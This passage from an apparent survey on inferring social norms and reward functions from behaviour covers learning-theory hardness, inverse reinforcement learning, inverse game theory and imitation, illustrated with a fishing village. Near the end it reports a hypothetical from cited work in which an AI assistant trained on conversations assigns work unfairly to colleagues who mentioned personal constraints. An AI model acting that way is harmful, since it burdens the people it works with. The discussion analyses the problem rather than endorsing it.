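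Kearns and Valiant asked whether learning would be easier if the learner could state her answer in any form, not just as an automaton. Their argument uses RSA encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a number with a public key but only the holder of a private key can easily decrypt it. A norm could permit an act if the number encrypted in it is odd. Anyone could produce labelled examples of this norm by choosing numbers, noting which are odd and encrypting them. A fast learner that did even slightly better than chance on new examples could then be used to break RSA.

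The private key is a short description of this norm, so a modest number of examples contains enough information to learn it, but the learner has no feasible way to extract that information. Kearns and Valiant show that logical formulas and finite automata of moderate size can express rules of this kind. If RSA is secure, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all of them from random examples. No actual village has such a norm, and the result does not show that ordinary norms are hard to learn. It does show that a norm may be infeasible to learn even if it fits in a small automaton.

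Giving the learner more information does not remove this obstacle. Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting*, studied a learner who sees only compliant sequences but is told after each step which next steps could still lead to compliance. If the norm permits a sequence only when certain steps take certain values, one example reveals the whole norm, because the learner can see every step at which only one option was open. But they proved that learning automata in general remains as hard as it is without the extra information.

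Their construction adds a final step that can make any sequence compliant, as if a fisher could settle every offence with a gift at the end of the season. Every option remains open until then, so the earlier hints reveal nothing. The only informative hint is whether the gift is optional, which is the same yes/no label the learner would have had without hints. The result also applies to neural networks and corrects an earlier workshop paper in which they claimed such learning was feasible.

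### Choosing what to test

A newcomer who can choose her own tests is in a better position. Dana Angluin's 1987 L* algorithm learns any finite automaton by asking two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a particular sequence of acts is permitted. In an equivalence query, she presents a complete conjecture about the norm and is either told that it is right or given an example on which it fails. Fisman's *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages* surveys later uses of the algorithm.

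L* keeps a table of histories and possible continuations, and uses membership queries to record whether each combination is permitted. If a continuation is permitted after one history and forbidden after another, the two histories must lead to different states. For example, keeping a borrowed net one more day and then returning it is permitted on the first day of the loan and forbidden on the third. When the table describes a complete automaton, the algorithm proposes it. Each counterexample then reveals at least one state the conjecture missed, so L* needs at most five conjectures for the five-state rule about nets. The total number of queries is polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

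Membership queries alone are not enough. If the norm forbids exactly one sequence of ten yes/no acts, a learner may have to test 1,023 sequences to find it. Equivalence queries seem to require a villager willing to check each conjecture, but Kearns and Valiant note that random examples can replace them. A newcomer can live by her conjecture until something contradicts it, and if nothing does for long enough, it is probably accurate. Automata are hard to learn from random examples alone, so being able to test particular cases makes a provable difference, assuming that the encryption behind this hardness result is secure.

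Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, studied other kinds of question, such as whether everything the learner believes is permitted really is. Her results concern the number of queries, but a newcomer also has to consider their consequences. A newcomer who tests a case by fishing may have to haul her own boat afterwards. She could instead ask someone who knows the answer and is willing to give it.

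### Learning from compliance alone

So far we have assumed that somebody tells the newcomer which occasions were forbidden. But often she sees only what people do, and if they comply, every example is permitted. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (2026) compares this with medical records, which list confirmed cases of a condition but rarely include confirmation that someone does not have it. A harbour log similarly lists only the trips people made.

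E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that some classes of rules are impossible to learn this way, even with unlimited time. One such class, for an endless series of numbered days, contains "fishing is permitted every day" and, for each finite list of days, "fishing is permitted only on these days". The learner sees the permitted days in any order, with repeats, and must eventually settle on the right rule for good. If she sees day 1 over and over, she must at some point conclude that only day 1 is permitted, since that might be the rule. She is then shown day 2 until she concludes that only days 1 and 2 are permitted, then day 3, and so on. If she keeps revising her list, she never settles on "every day", although she eventually sees every day. If she stops revising it at some point, she fails to learn the finite list of days she has been shown so far.

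Examples of forbidden days would solve her problem. She could guess "every day" until she saw a forbidden day, and from then on guess the list of permitted days she had seen. Gold's proof also requires infinitely many candidate rules, so it does not apply to the sixteen situations in the village. There the newcomer can always guess that fishing is permitted only in the situations where she has seen it. If every permitted situation eventually appears, she will end up with the right rule, but she will never know that she has, because an unseen situation may be forbidden or may just not have come up yet.

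This cautious guess never permits a forbidden trip, but it may not match any rule in her hypothesis class. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* proves that finite VC dimension is not enough when the learner must answer with a rule from the class. The class must also satisfy a condition that limits how much its rules wrongly permit outside the cases the sample settles. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) shows that, in the worst case, some classes of finite VC dimension cannot be learned from permitted cases, even when such cases are guaranteed to be common. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) examines learning from permitted cases when the learner can also test cases.

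The newcomer might only try to find new acts that the norm permits, without identifying the norm. *On Computational Hardness of Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) lists as an open problem whether this is computationally easier for norms that automata can express. It notes that the hardness of predicting permitted next steps does not immediately carry over to finding permitted acts.

### Why an absence can be informative

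Gold's learner has to cope with any order of examples, however misleading. Compliance is much more informative if the learner can assume something about how the examples arise. Suppose people fish equally often in each permitted situation. With no norm, each trip has a 1/16 chance of falling in any particular situation. Rule A permits only eight situations, so the chance for each is 1/8. Every trip at a healthy stock is therefore twice as likely under Rule A as under no norm, and five such trips favour Rule A by 2⁵ = 32 to 1.

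This is the size principle, which *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference* (Tenenbaum and Griffiths, 2001) helped to establish in psychology. Among the hypotheses that fit the examples, those that allow fewer possibilities gain more support from each example. Rule B permits twelve situations, so each trip favours it over no norm by a factor of only 16/12, or 4/3. The odds are just under 32 to 1 after twelve trips and exceed 32 to 1 after the thirteenth.

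| Norm | Literals | Situations permitted | Trips needed for odds of 32 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Rule B | 2 | 12 | 13 |
| Forbidden when the stock is low or it is spawning season | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Rule C | 4 to 32 | 8 | 5 |

Rule B is harder to detect than Rule A because its exception for elders makes it forbid less, not because it is longer. The norm "low or spawning" is just as long as Rule B, yet three trips are enough to detect it. Rule C is as easy to detect as Rule A, if the newcomer has thought of it.

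A rule's length matters when she has to choose among many rules that fit. After trips in five different situations, the rule "only these five situations are permitted" fits better than Rule A by a factor of (8/5)⁵, or about 10. The size principle alone would lead her to memorise what she had seen. To prefer Rule A, she must initially have considered it more than ten times as likely as the five-situation rule. If she halves a rule's initial probability for every extra bit in its description, it is enough for Rule A to be four bits shorter. Her initial opinion also affects whether she concludes that there is a norm at all. If she gave Rule A a 1% chance against 99% for no norm, five trips would raise it only to about 24%.

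Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argue in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* that the size principle can explain how people learn subtle moral distinctions from little evidence, without an innate moral grammar. This is a plausible account of what a rational learner could do, but the evidence that people reason this way is mixed. Fernbach (2006) found in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction* that participants followed the principle more often when he made it explicit that the examples came from the category in question, but even then they did not follow it consistently.

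They had some reason to be careful, because the calculation depends heavily on where the examples come from. If the stock is low on only one occasion in ten, each trip at a healthy stock favours Rule A by a factor of 10/9, so it takes 33 trips to reach 32 to 1. If the fishers never go out at low stock anyway, because the catch would not cover the cost of the fuel, their trips are no evidence for Rule A.

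### Observations from people who interact

The sample-size bounds require independent observations, but people in a community do not act independently. If twenty boats stay in because their crews saw one respected skipper stay in, the newcomer has closer to one observation than twenty. A run of 140 mornings may likewise contain only a few distinct spells of low stock.

A newcomer learning a rule needs more observations when some of the labels are wrong. If labels are wrong at random with probability η, the number she needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)². With 10% of labels wrong, she needs about 1.6 times as many observations, and with 40% wrong, 25 times as many. But mistakes in sanctioning are often not random. If nobody reproaches the harbourmaster's brother when he breaks a rule, watching him for longer will make the newcomer more confident that what he does is permitted.

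Finally, the guarantee applies only to the mix of situations in which she learned. Kearns and Valiant point out that a learner can ignore very rare examples because they contribute little to the measured error. If 5% of the occasions she sees fall in the spawning season, she can be wrong about every one of them and still meet a 10% error target. In the spring, when every occasion falls in the spawning season, she could be wrong every day. More observations from the same mix eventually correct this, but only for situations that occur in it, and fishers who expect a penalty may avoid some situations altogether.

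## Why the same behaviour can fit several norms

A newcomer who has seen too little of the spawning season can watch again in the spring, but further observation won't fill every gap in her knowledge. Two different norms, or a norm and no norm, can lead people to behave in exactly the same way. A norm is identifiable if unlimited observations of the available kind would single it out. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) addresses the equivalent problem for rewards. The learner assumes a function that maps an agent's rewards in a given environment to the agent's behaviour. If this function maps two different rewards to the same behaviour, the learner can't work out which one the agent has, however much of that behaviour it observes.

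A fisher who stays ashore when stock is low may be following Rule A, but he may also expect a poor catch, prefer not to fish, be following a convention or face a physical obstacle. He may also fear a violent neighbour who wants the fish, which is a threat with no shared rule behind it. To judge whether there is a norm, the newcomer has to compare how likely the fisher would be to stay ashore with a norm and without one.

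### How much one act of restraint shows

Assume noisily rational choice with β = 1, and suppose that breaking the norm lowers a fisher's utility by 4, through fines or guilt. If fishing would otherwise raise it by g, he stays ashore with probability 1/(1 + e^g) without the norm and 1/(1 + e^(g−4)) with it. The second probability divided by the first measures how strongly his staying ashore supports the norm.

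| Gain from fishing | Stays ashore without the norm | Stays ashore with the norm | Evidence for the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 88% | 7.4 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 45% | 98% | 2.2 to 1 |
| −2 | 88% | 99.8% | 1.1 to 1 |

Restraint is good evidence of a norm only when it goes against the fisher's own interest. The newcomer learns as much from one morning when he stays ashore and gives up a gain of 2 as from about sixteen mornings when he stays ashore and avoids a loss of 2. If his boat has a hole in it, he stays ashore with or without the norm, so she learns nothing. Restraint is stronger evidence when the possible gain is larger, up to a likelihood ratio of e⁴, or about 55 to 1, but it is also rarer. A fisher who could gain 6 stays ashore on only 12% of mornings even with the norm.

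To infer a norm from how often a fisher goes out, the newcomer must know what the fisher would gain from the trip. Suppose one fisher would gain 2 from a trip but lose 4 for breaking a norm, while another would lose 2 from the trip and has no norm against it. Going out leaves each of them 2 worse off, so both go out on 12% of mornings. Watching them for another thousand mornings would measure that rate more precisely but wouldn't show which one has the norm. A higher price for fish wouldn't show this either if it added the same amount to both men's gains.

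The newcomer could separate these explanations by comparing people the norm binds with people it exempts. Suppose elders, whom Rule B exempts, go out on 88% of low-stock mornings and younger fishers on 12%. A norm that lowers the value of a trip by 4 for younger fishers would produce this difference. But the newcomer has to assume that both groups would otherwise gain equally from a trip.

### Many people, and what they do to offenders

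Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, point out that a learner can pool observations of several people to infer a norm, because the norm applies to everyone in the community. The learner can't do the same to infer one person's desires, because desires differ from person to person.

Pooling observations of different people can help a great deal. Suppose the newcomer thinks each fisher is equally likely to gain 2 or lose 2 from a trip. If she sees one man stay ashore ten times, the evidence favours the norm by only about 4.5 to 1, because he may be one of those who would lose. If she sees ten men stay ashore once each, it favours the norm by about 550 to 1, because without a norm most of them would need their own reason to stay. This calculation assumes that their reasons are independent, which would be false if the price of fuel kept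 all ten at home.

Visible sanctions provide another kind of evidence. Tan and Ong described two scenes to 200 participants in the United States. In one, someone leaves a tray on a restaurant table, and an onlooker may or may not ask them to return it. In the other, someone drops paper in the street in front of a witness. Participants thought a norm was less likely to exist after the offence, and more likely again if the witness objected.

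Tan and Ong also compared these judgements with several models. A model in which both norms and desires influence behaviour correlated at 0.94 with the tray judgements and 0.93 with the littering judgements. A model with norms alone had correlations of only 0.38 and 0.46. A model with desires alone did as well as the combined model for trays but worse for littering, at 0.77, so only the littering scene gives much evidence that people consider both causes. Participants also expected a norm to change what people want. This makes payoffs harder to measure, since a man who has lived under Rule A for decades may no longer want to fish a low stock.

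A sanction can mislead too. A neighbour who refuses to help haul a boat may be enforcing Rule A, continuing an old quarrel or trying to keep a competitor ashore. As with restraint, his refusal is better evidence of a norm if he loses something by refusing.

Some parts of a norm may never produce visible sanctions. If the elders have all become too frail to fish when the stock is low, a village with Rule A and a village with Rule B will look the same. The newcomer will not find out how the village treats an elder who goes out, how heavy any penalty would be or who would impose it.

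### Inferring what one agent wants

Inverse reinforcement learning is the standard method for inferring an agent's reward function, a numerical description of what it wants, from its behaviour in a known environment. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, credits Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell with introducing the problem in 2000 and noticing its main difficulty, which is that infinitely many reward functions may fit the same behaviour in a fixed environment. *Computational Rationalization* (2013), by Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, describes the extreme case, in which an agent gets zero reward whatever it does, so any behaviour is rational for it.

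Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling all of a fisher's rewards, or adding 10 to each, doesn't change his best choice. But it matters whether a man who stays ashore when stock is low wants to protect the fish or just dislikes small catches. If he only dislikes small catches, he will go out once he has a net that fills even when fish are scarce. Amin and Singh propose watching the agent in many environments. An observer who saw an optimal agent in every possible environment could remove all the harmful ambiguity.

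Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that an observer can recover a noisily rational agent's reward, up to an added constant, from its behaviour either in sufficiently different environments or under two different discount factors. A discount factor sets how much less a future reward counts than an immediate one. For example, a fisher who expects to move away soon gives next year's catch less weight than his neighbours do. If he otherwise wants the same things but fishes the low stock while they don't, they are probably protecting future catches.

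Cao and colleagues assume that the reward stays the same when the environment changes. When a fisher moves to another village, his tastes stay the same but the old norm no longer applies. A learner who allows for this can use the move to separate his tastes from the norm, while one who expects a single reward function to explain his behaviour in both villages will mistake the change of norm for part of his tastes.

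Observing several imperfect agents can also narrow the possibilities. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) sets a limit on how far each agent's behaviour falls short of the best and keeps only the rewards that fit all the agents within those limits, so the result depends on the limits being right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that no simple model can fully capture how people's preferences lead to their behaviour. A learner's model may therefore be wrong, in addition to the problem that several answers may fit the same behaviour.

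### When the agent may be irrational

Watching an agent in more environments helps only if the learner knows something about how the agent chooses. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider a learner without this knowledge. They assume the learner already knows what the agent does in every situation, so further watching adds nothing. The learner then has to split this behaviour into a reward function and a "planner", the procedure that turns the reward into action.

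Without further assumptions, any reward fits any behaviour, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward is. The natural response is to prefer the shortest explanation, as the newcomer did when she chose among rules. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not work here. Applied to a fisher who follows Rule A, their argument produces three absurd explanations:

- He wants nothing, and his planner makes him follow Rule A regardless.
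- He wants only to perform whichever act Rule A leads him to at that moment, and he does what he wants most.
- He wants to avoid performing those acts, and he always does what he wants least.

All three absurd explanations are short. Applying a complete explanation's planner to its reward produces the fisher's behaviour, so the explanation can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. Each absurd explanation adds only a line or two to that description. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible explanation must be longer, because it would also have to include details such as how strongly each bias affects him and when. They mention an experiment in which irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and ask why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their arguments for the conjecture are only qualitative.

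A separate part of their argument doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we start from the true explanation, reverse everything the fisher wants, and reverse his planner so that it pursues the opposite of its reward, the behaviour stays the same and the description grows by no more than two negations. So even if the true explanation were the shortest, its opposite would be almost as short. This could have serious consequences for a machine that acted on the reward it inferred. Using a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever such a machine does, some reward that fits the evidence makes its loss at least half the worst possible.

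One objection is that description length depends on the language, and in some language the true explanation is a single symbol. They concede this, but reply that "the opposite of" is easy to write in any reasonable language. This seems right, since a language chosen to make the true explanation short would already contain the answer.

Another reply is that apparent irrationality may be the best use of limited time and attention, which would rule out most planners. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult to apply, and they object that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. They are more hopeful about an approach, then under anonymous review, that starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit a systematically biased agent. This approach doesn't refute their argument, because starting near noisy rationality is an assumption that doesn't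 come from the behaviour.

They argue that learners need a few assumptions of this kind, about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about what others want, so they must already share some of these assumptions. A newcomer in the village may only need to assume that people generally pursue what they want. This rules out a fisher who always does what he wants least, but it does not settle whether a man who stays ashore is resisting temptation or has no wish to go.

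### Payoffs behind an equilibrium

A fisher's decision to stay ashore may depend partly on what he expects others to do. In inverse game theory, the learner therefore looks for payoffs that would make the observed behaviour of several agents an equilibrium. In *Inverse Game Theory*, Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016) study games whose payoffs depend on a small number of parameters. They start from a correlated equilibrium, in which players may coordinate using a shared signal, such as a traffic light. A polynomial-time algorithm can find payoffs that fit if the learner knows the game's structure, such as whose choices affect whom, but the problem is NP-hard if the learner must also infer that structure. Payoffs that fit the observed behaviour may still differ from the players' true payoffs.

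Waugh and colleagues avoid this problem by trying to predict behaviour without recovering the true payoffs. They describe each outcome by known features, such as travel time and distance for drivers choosing a route, and players attach unknown weights to these features. A player's regret is what the player could have gained by choosing differently. Waugh and colleagues require the predicted behaviour to involve no more regret than the observed behaviour, whatever the weights are. Many predictions may meet this requirement, so they choose the one with the greatest entropy, which adds the fewest further assumptions. They tested the method on a simulated routing game and on data about hotel chains in Texas. Such a prediction might be enough for a newcomer who only wants to know whether the boats will go out tomorrow, but she could not use it to decide whether staying ashore is a duty.

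A learner who observes only one equilibrium can infer very little about what would happen outside it. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a stag hunt, where two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but each can catch a hare alone. If both hunt the stag, the learner can conclude that neither would gain by switching to hare while the other keeps hunting stag. This observation doesn't constrain the other payoffs. One set of payoffs that fits gives each hunter −10 if both hunt hare, even though hunting hare is the safe choice in the original game.

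In the village, too, two fishers who stay ashore because of a sanction worth 2 behave just like two conditional followers of a norm, who hold back as long as they expect each other to. If one began to fish, the other would still stay ashore if he feared the sanction, but would go out too if he were a conditional follower. An observer who has only seen both stay ashore cannot predict what the other would do.

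The learner might report every set of payoffs that fits, instead of choosing one. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) shows that even this can be impossible if the learner assumes an exact equilibrium. If a fisher never goes out, the learner can conclude that staying ashore is at least as good for him as fishing. But if he goes out on one morning in a million, the two must be equally good, because in an exact equilibrium he would never choose the worse one. A learner with a finite harbour log can't distinguish "never" from "almost never", yet the two cases allow very different payoffs.

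Barbara and colleagues restore learnability by assuming a minimum frequency for every action that players use. If that minimum is 1%, for example, a learner who watches for about 300 mornings has a 95% chance of seeing any given action the fisher uses. Another option is to assume only an approximate equilibrium, in which players may do slightly worse than their best. The learner then gets a set of payoffs that fit the behaviour and needs another reason to choose among them.

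### What mistakes reveal

Mistakes can make payoffs easier to learn. A perfect chooser never goes fishing at a loss, whether the loss is 2 or 0.1. A noisy chooser with β = 1 goes out on 12% of mornings if the loss is 2, and on almost half of them if it is 0.1. Wu, Fang and colleagues prove in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) that this smooth relation between payoffs and behaviour makes learning more efficient in games where a follower responds to a leader.

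Freihaut and Ramponi show that noise in players' behaviour can help a learner infer their payoffs, but only up to a point. In a noisy version of their stag hunt, one hunter chooses stag 78% of the time and the other 89%. If the learner knows how noisy each hunter is and that both have the same payoffs, it can solve two equations to find that stag is worth about 3 more than hare when the partner hunts stag, and that hare is worth about 1 more than stag when the partner hunts hare. In most games, however, noisy behaviour reveals only the average reward of each action, given what the other player usually does. For example, the learner might find out what a fisher gains from a trip on a typical morning, but not what he would gain if all the others stayed ashore.

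The average is enough to recover the payoffs, up to a constant, if one player's gain is the other's loss and each payoff is the sum of two parts, one for each player's action. But assuming that payoffs split this way excludes much of what a learner might want to know about a norm. For example, a conditional follower's willingness to hold back depends on what others do, so his payoff can't be split into a separate part for each player's action.

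*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for identifying payoffs in noisy two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss. If one player has m actions and the other has n, their choice frequencies provide m + n − 2 equations. With two actions each, that makes only two equations for a payoff table with four entries. The learner therefore has to describe the payoffs using d known features with unknown weights. If d of the equations are independent, the learner can identify the weights. Otherwise, a range of weights fits the same behaviour. The condition does not cover games such as fishing a shared stock, where everyone loses if the stock collapses.

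Liao and colleagues also assume that the learner knows how noisy the players are. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) shows that without this knowledge, the learner cannot distinguish a careful player with little at stake from a careless player with a lot at stake, because the two behave identically. For example, a fisher with β = 2 who would gain 1 from a trip and lose 2 for a violation goes out as often as one with β = 1 who would gain 2 and lose 4. Virk and colleagues recover both the payoffs and the noise if the learner knows the overall scale of the payoffs, the equations are sufficiently independent and the players do not choose completely at random. If the learner gets the scale wrong, it can still recover the relative importance of the features. In the fishing example, it would learn that the loss from a violation is twice the gain from a trip, but not whether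 either amount is large.

### Changing the incentives

An observer who can change the agents' circumstances can learn more than one who only watches. Suppose an inspector checks the harbour on half of all mornings, chosen at random. One fisher gains 1 from a trip and loses 2 if the inspector catches him. Another gains 3 and loses 6. Both expect to break even, so with β = 1 each goes out half the time, and an observer cannot tell them apart. If the inspector starts checking three mornings in four, the first fisher goes out on 38% of mornings and the second on 18%.

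Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study a leader who announces a policy and a noisily rational follower who responds to it. They prove that in some games, no algorithm given responses to only one policy can guarantee the leader a nearly optimal policy with probability above one half, however many responses it receives. They also give an algorithm that chooses informative policies to try. With this algorithm, the leader's shortfall from the best policy shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K after K interactions, so halving the shortfall takes about four times as many interactions. No algorithm can improve on this dependence on K in the worst case.

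They judge success by whether the leader ends up with a good policy, so the learned reward need not be exactly right. In one of the applications they test, a ranger wants to deter poachers and doesn't have to know why a poacher stays away. But an overseer who wants to know what rule an agent follows does need to know why the agent acts as it does. Varying the patrols can show how much a fisher fears getting caught, but a fisher who stays ashore when he knows nobody is checking may be following a norm or may just dislike fishing.

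Payments have a similar limit. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) considers an outsider who can pay agents according to what they do and send them signals. The outsider can learn their payoffs even if they have not reached an equilibrium, as long as they learn from experience well enough that, over time, no single fixed action would have served them much better. In the village, the smallest payment that gets a fisher to go out measures his reluctance in money, but not how much of it comes from the norm. The inspector could find that out by offering the same payment to an elder whom the norm exempts, if he knew that the two men felt the same about fishing and that neither would change his behaviour to influence later offers.

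## When the agents being watched adapt, teach or conceal

A fisher who expects further offers has a reason to turn down the first one, because the more reluctant he seems, the more the inspector will offer next time. Villagers may also change their behaviour in response to the newcomer, and some will care what she concludes. Most of the methods so far assume that villagers behave as they would if nobody were learning from them.

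### Copying people who respond to what you do

A newcomer who can't work out a norm can still try to copy what villagers do. She has to learn what they do in sixteen situations if their behaviour depends only on the four facts, and in far more if it also depends on what has happened between them before. Suppose two skippers share a slipway, and each decides every morning whether to launch early or late. One morning can go four ways, so ten mornings can go 4¹⁰ ways, or about a million, and thirty mornings about 10¹⁸ ways. A skipper's strategy can prescribe a different choice after each of these histories. The data that pure imitation requires therefore grows exponentially with the length of the game, as Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents*.

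They ask whether a newcomer can manage with less data if the villagers are sensible and get on with each other. In their model, two agents play the same game for T rounds. Each has N possible actions and a private type that determines its payoffs. The newcomer has records of K earlier games between villagers, with their types, but she does not know the type of her new partner. They make two assumptions about villagers:

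- Consistency: whatever the partner does, a villager very probably earns on average at most ε less than the best single action would have earned against the same moves. In other words, the villager has low regret.
- Compatibility: when two villagers meet, each very probably comes within ε of the payoff from some Pareto-optimal equilibrium. This is an equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for one player without making the other worse off.

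They call a population with both properties socially intelligent. They judge the newcomer by her "altruistic regret", which is how far her partner's payoff falls short of what he would get in the Pareto-optimal equilibrium that is worst for him.

A newcomer may be unable to learn to cooperate with a population, even from infinite data, if all she can assume is that its members have low regret. Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin prove this in the published version of their paper, *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate in Populations of Socially Rational Agents* (2025), using a game where each player's payoff depends only on what the other does. In the village, this could be a shared winch whose handle each skipper leaves up or down for the next user. Some skippers get 4 if they find it up and 2 if they find it down, and others the reverse. Where a skipper leaves the handle doesn't affect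 his own payoff, so he has nothing to regret, and all of them may leave it down whichever position they like to find. Nobody is hiding anything, but the newcomer can't tell from the records what a new partner wants. She has to guess, and half the time she will guess wrong and her partner will get 2 instead of 4 every morning.

Compatibility alone is not enough either, because villagers who get on with each other may still punish an outsider, however much they lose by it. Suppose every villager opens with three acts, each chosen from ten, and his partner must give the one correct reply in the fourth round. There are 1,000 possible openings, and knowing the reply to one does not help with another. If the reply is wrong, the villager stops cooperating for good, even though he then earns nothing himself. A lower bound proved by Bandyopadhyay and colleagues implies that if a newcomer has 1,000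 records, her partner loses on average at least 17% of what he could have earned in the remaining rounds. With 10,000 records the bound falls to 1.7%, but she needs about ten times as many records for each act added to the opening. The problem can arise even without permanent punishment, since Loftin and colleagues cite an earlier result by Robert Loftin and Frans Oliehoek that more forgiving partners can still keep an outsider's regret close to half the maximum.

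Villagers with both properties can still have such greetings, but only short ones. A greeting uses up rounds in which a villager might have earned more, so a consistent villager can spend only about εT rounds on it. The number of records a newcomer needs can still grow exponentially with the length of the greeting. A newcomer with no records cannot count on cooperating, however sensible the villagers are.

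### Imitate, then commit

The newcomer can take advantage of the villagers' low regret by imitating them only for a short opening phase. She then counts how often each combination of actions occurred. She picks one of her partner's actions at random, in proportion to how often he used it, and looks at how often she took each of her own actions when he used it. For the rest of the game, she acts with those frequencies, regardless of what he does.

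Suppose that on six of the first ten mornings her partner launched early and she launched late, and on the other four they did the reverse. She then picks one launch time and keeps to it, choosing late with probability 0.6 and early with probability 0.4. Her partner can respond with the launch time that went with hers in the opening phase, which on average earns him what he earned then. Since he has low regret, he will do about that well or better. If the opening phase was long enough for two villagers to reach a good equilibrium, he earns nearly what he would have earned with another villager, without her having to work out why the villagers act as they do.

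This strategy needs fewer records because the number required now grows exponentially with the length of the opening phase. The upper bound on the partner's average loss contains the term N^(2(t+1)) × t × log K / K, where t is the number of rounds she imitates. The other terms reflect how far the villagers fall short of perfect consistency and compatibility. With two actions and five rounds of imitation, about 3.1 million records reduce this term to 0.1. If she imitates throughout a hundred-round game, the same formula gives nearly 10⁶⁶ records. The bound is probably very loose, since five rounds have only 1,024 possible histories, but the difference between the two cases is too large for that to matter.

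The assumptions exclude much of what people usually mean by a norm. In the fishing game with payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 0, the only equilibrium without sanctions is for both men to fish, so two socially intelligent fishers would both fish. A neighbour who keeps punishing an offender even though it lowers his own payoff also has high regret, which violates the consistency assumption. The result therefore applies best to conventions, and to norms whose sanctions barely reduce the enforcer's payoff.

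Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025), in *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, apply the model to AI assistants trained on conversations between people. They imagine an assistant that assigns work unfairly to colleagues who have mentioned personal constraints, so the colleagues stop mentioning them. People in the training conversations may never have done this, so the assistant has not learned to ask. They suggest that direct imitation may be the wrong training objective for long collaborations. They argue this from the theory and report no experiment to support it.

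### Predicting someone who is predicting you

The newcomer who commits to a fixed way of acting no longer has to predict her partner, but players who keep adjusting to each other do. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) shows that such players can learn to predict each other. Each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, revises them by Bayes' rule and chooses what is best given those beliefs. If the beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players really use, the players eventually predict the course of the game accurately, and their play approaches an equilibrium. It is enough, for example, that each player gives the others' true strategies some positive probability, however small. Even then, players may stay wrong about things that never happen, such as the penalty for an offence that nobody commits.

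The condition on beliefs is harder to meet than it looks. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996 working paper; published in *Econometrica* in 1997) shows why with a game that fits an inspector and a poacher. Every morning, each chooses the north or the south cove. The inspector wants to be where the poacher is, and the poacher wants to be where the inspector isn't. Each thinks the other will go north every day, go south every day or toss a coin each morning, and gives all three some probability.

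If either man used one of the three strategies, the other would learn to predict him. But a man who can learn should act on what he learns, and none of the three strategies lets him do that. He would do better to see where the other man goes on the first morning and respond to that from then on. Suppose both go north on the first morning. The inspector then stays in the north, while the poacher moves south for good. Because the inspector has seen the poacher in both coves, he concludes that the poacher is tossing a coin. That would make neither cove better than the other, so he sees no reason to move and never stops believing that he has an even chance of catching the poacher.

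Considering more strategies does not solve the problem. Nachbar proves this for sets of strategies he calls neutral. Roughly, a neutral set doesn't depend on the payoffs, treats players and actions alike, and includes trivial variants of its members. Suppose one of the inspector's best plans in such a set names a single cove for each morning, whatever has happened before. The poacher's set then contains a plan that always goes to the other cove. If the inspector can learn to predict that plan, he will do better by departing from his own, so his plan was not one of the best.

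The strategies that satisfy a standard complexity limit, such as remembering only the last few mornings, form a neutral set. If a player can learn to predict all of these strategies, his own best response therefore exceeds the limit. Raising the limit only makes the best response more complex. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) generalises the impossibility result.

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem is consistent with Nachbar's. Kalai and Lehrer assume that players' beliefs allow for what the others will do. Nachbar shows that keeping an open mind about a wide range of simple strategies does not guarantee this, though he doesn't claim that learning must fail.

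Rational players who do not know each other's payoffs may also be unable to learn to predict each other. Foster and Young (2001) prove in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* that in some games every learning rule fails. If the inspector predicts the poacher well, one cove will almost always be slightly better for the inspector, so he will go there for certain. A poacher who also predicts well will foresee this and go elsewhere, so the inspector's prediction will be wrong. Both can be right only if at least one of them chooses at random, and a rational player does that only when his options are exactly equal in value. If the payoffs are drawn at random from some range, the probability of an exact tie is zero.

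An outsider can still find regularities. Foster and Young note that the players' average behaviour may settle into a stable pattern even though neither can predict the other's next move. A researcher who only records how often each cove is used may therefore learn more than the inspector, whose choices affect what the poacher does.

### When a preference for simple rules changes behaviour

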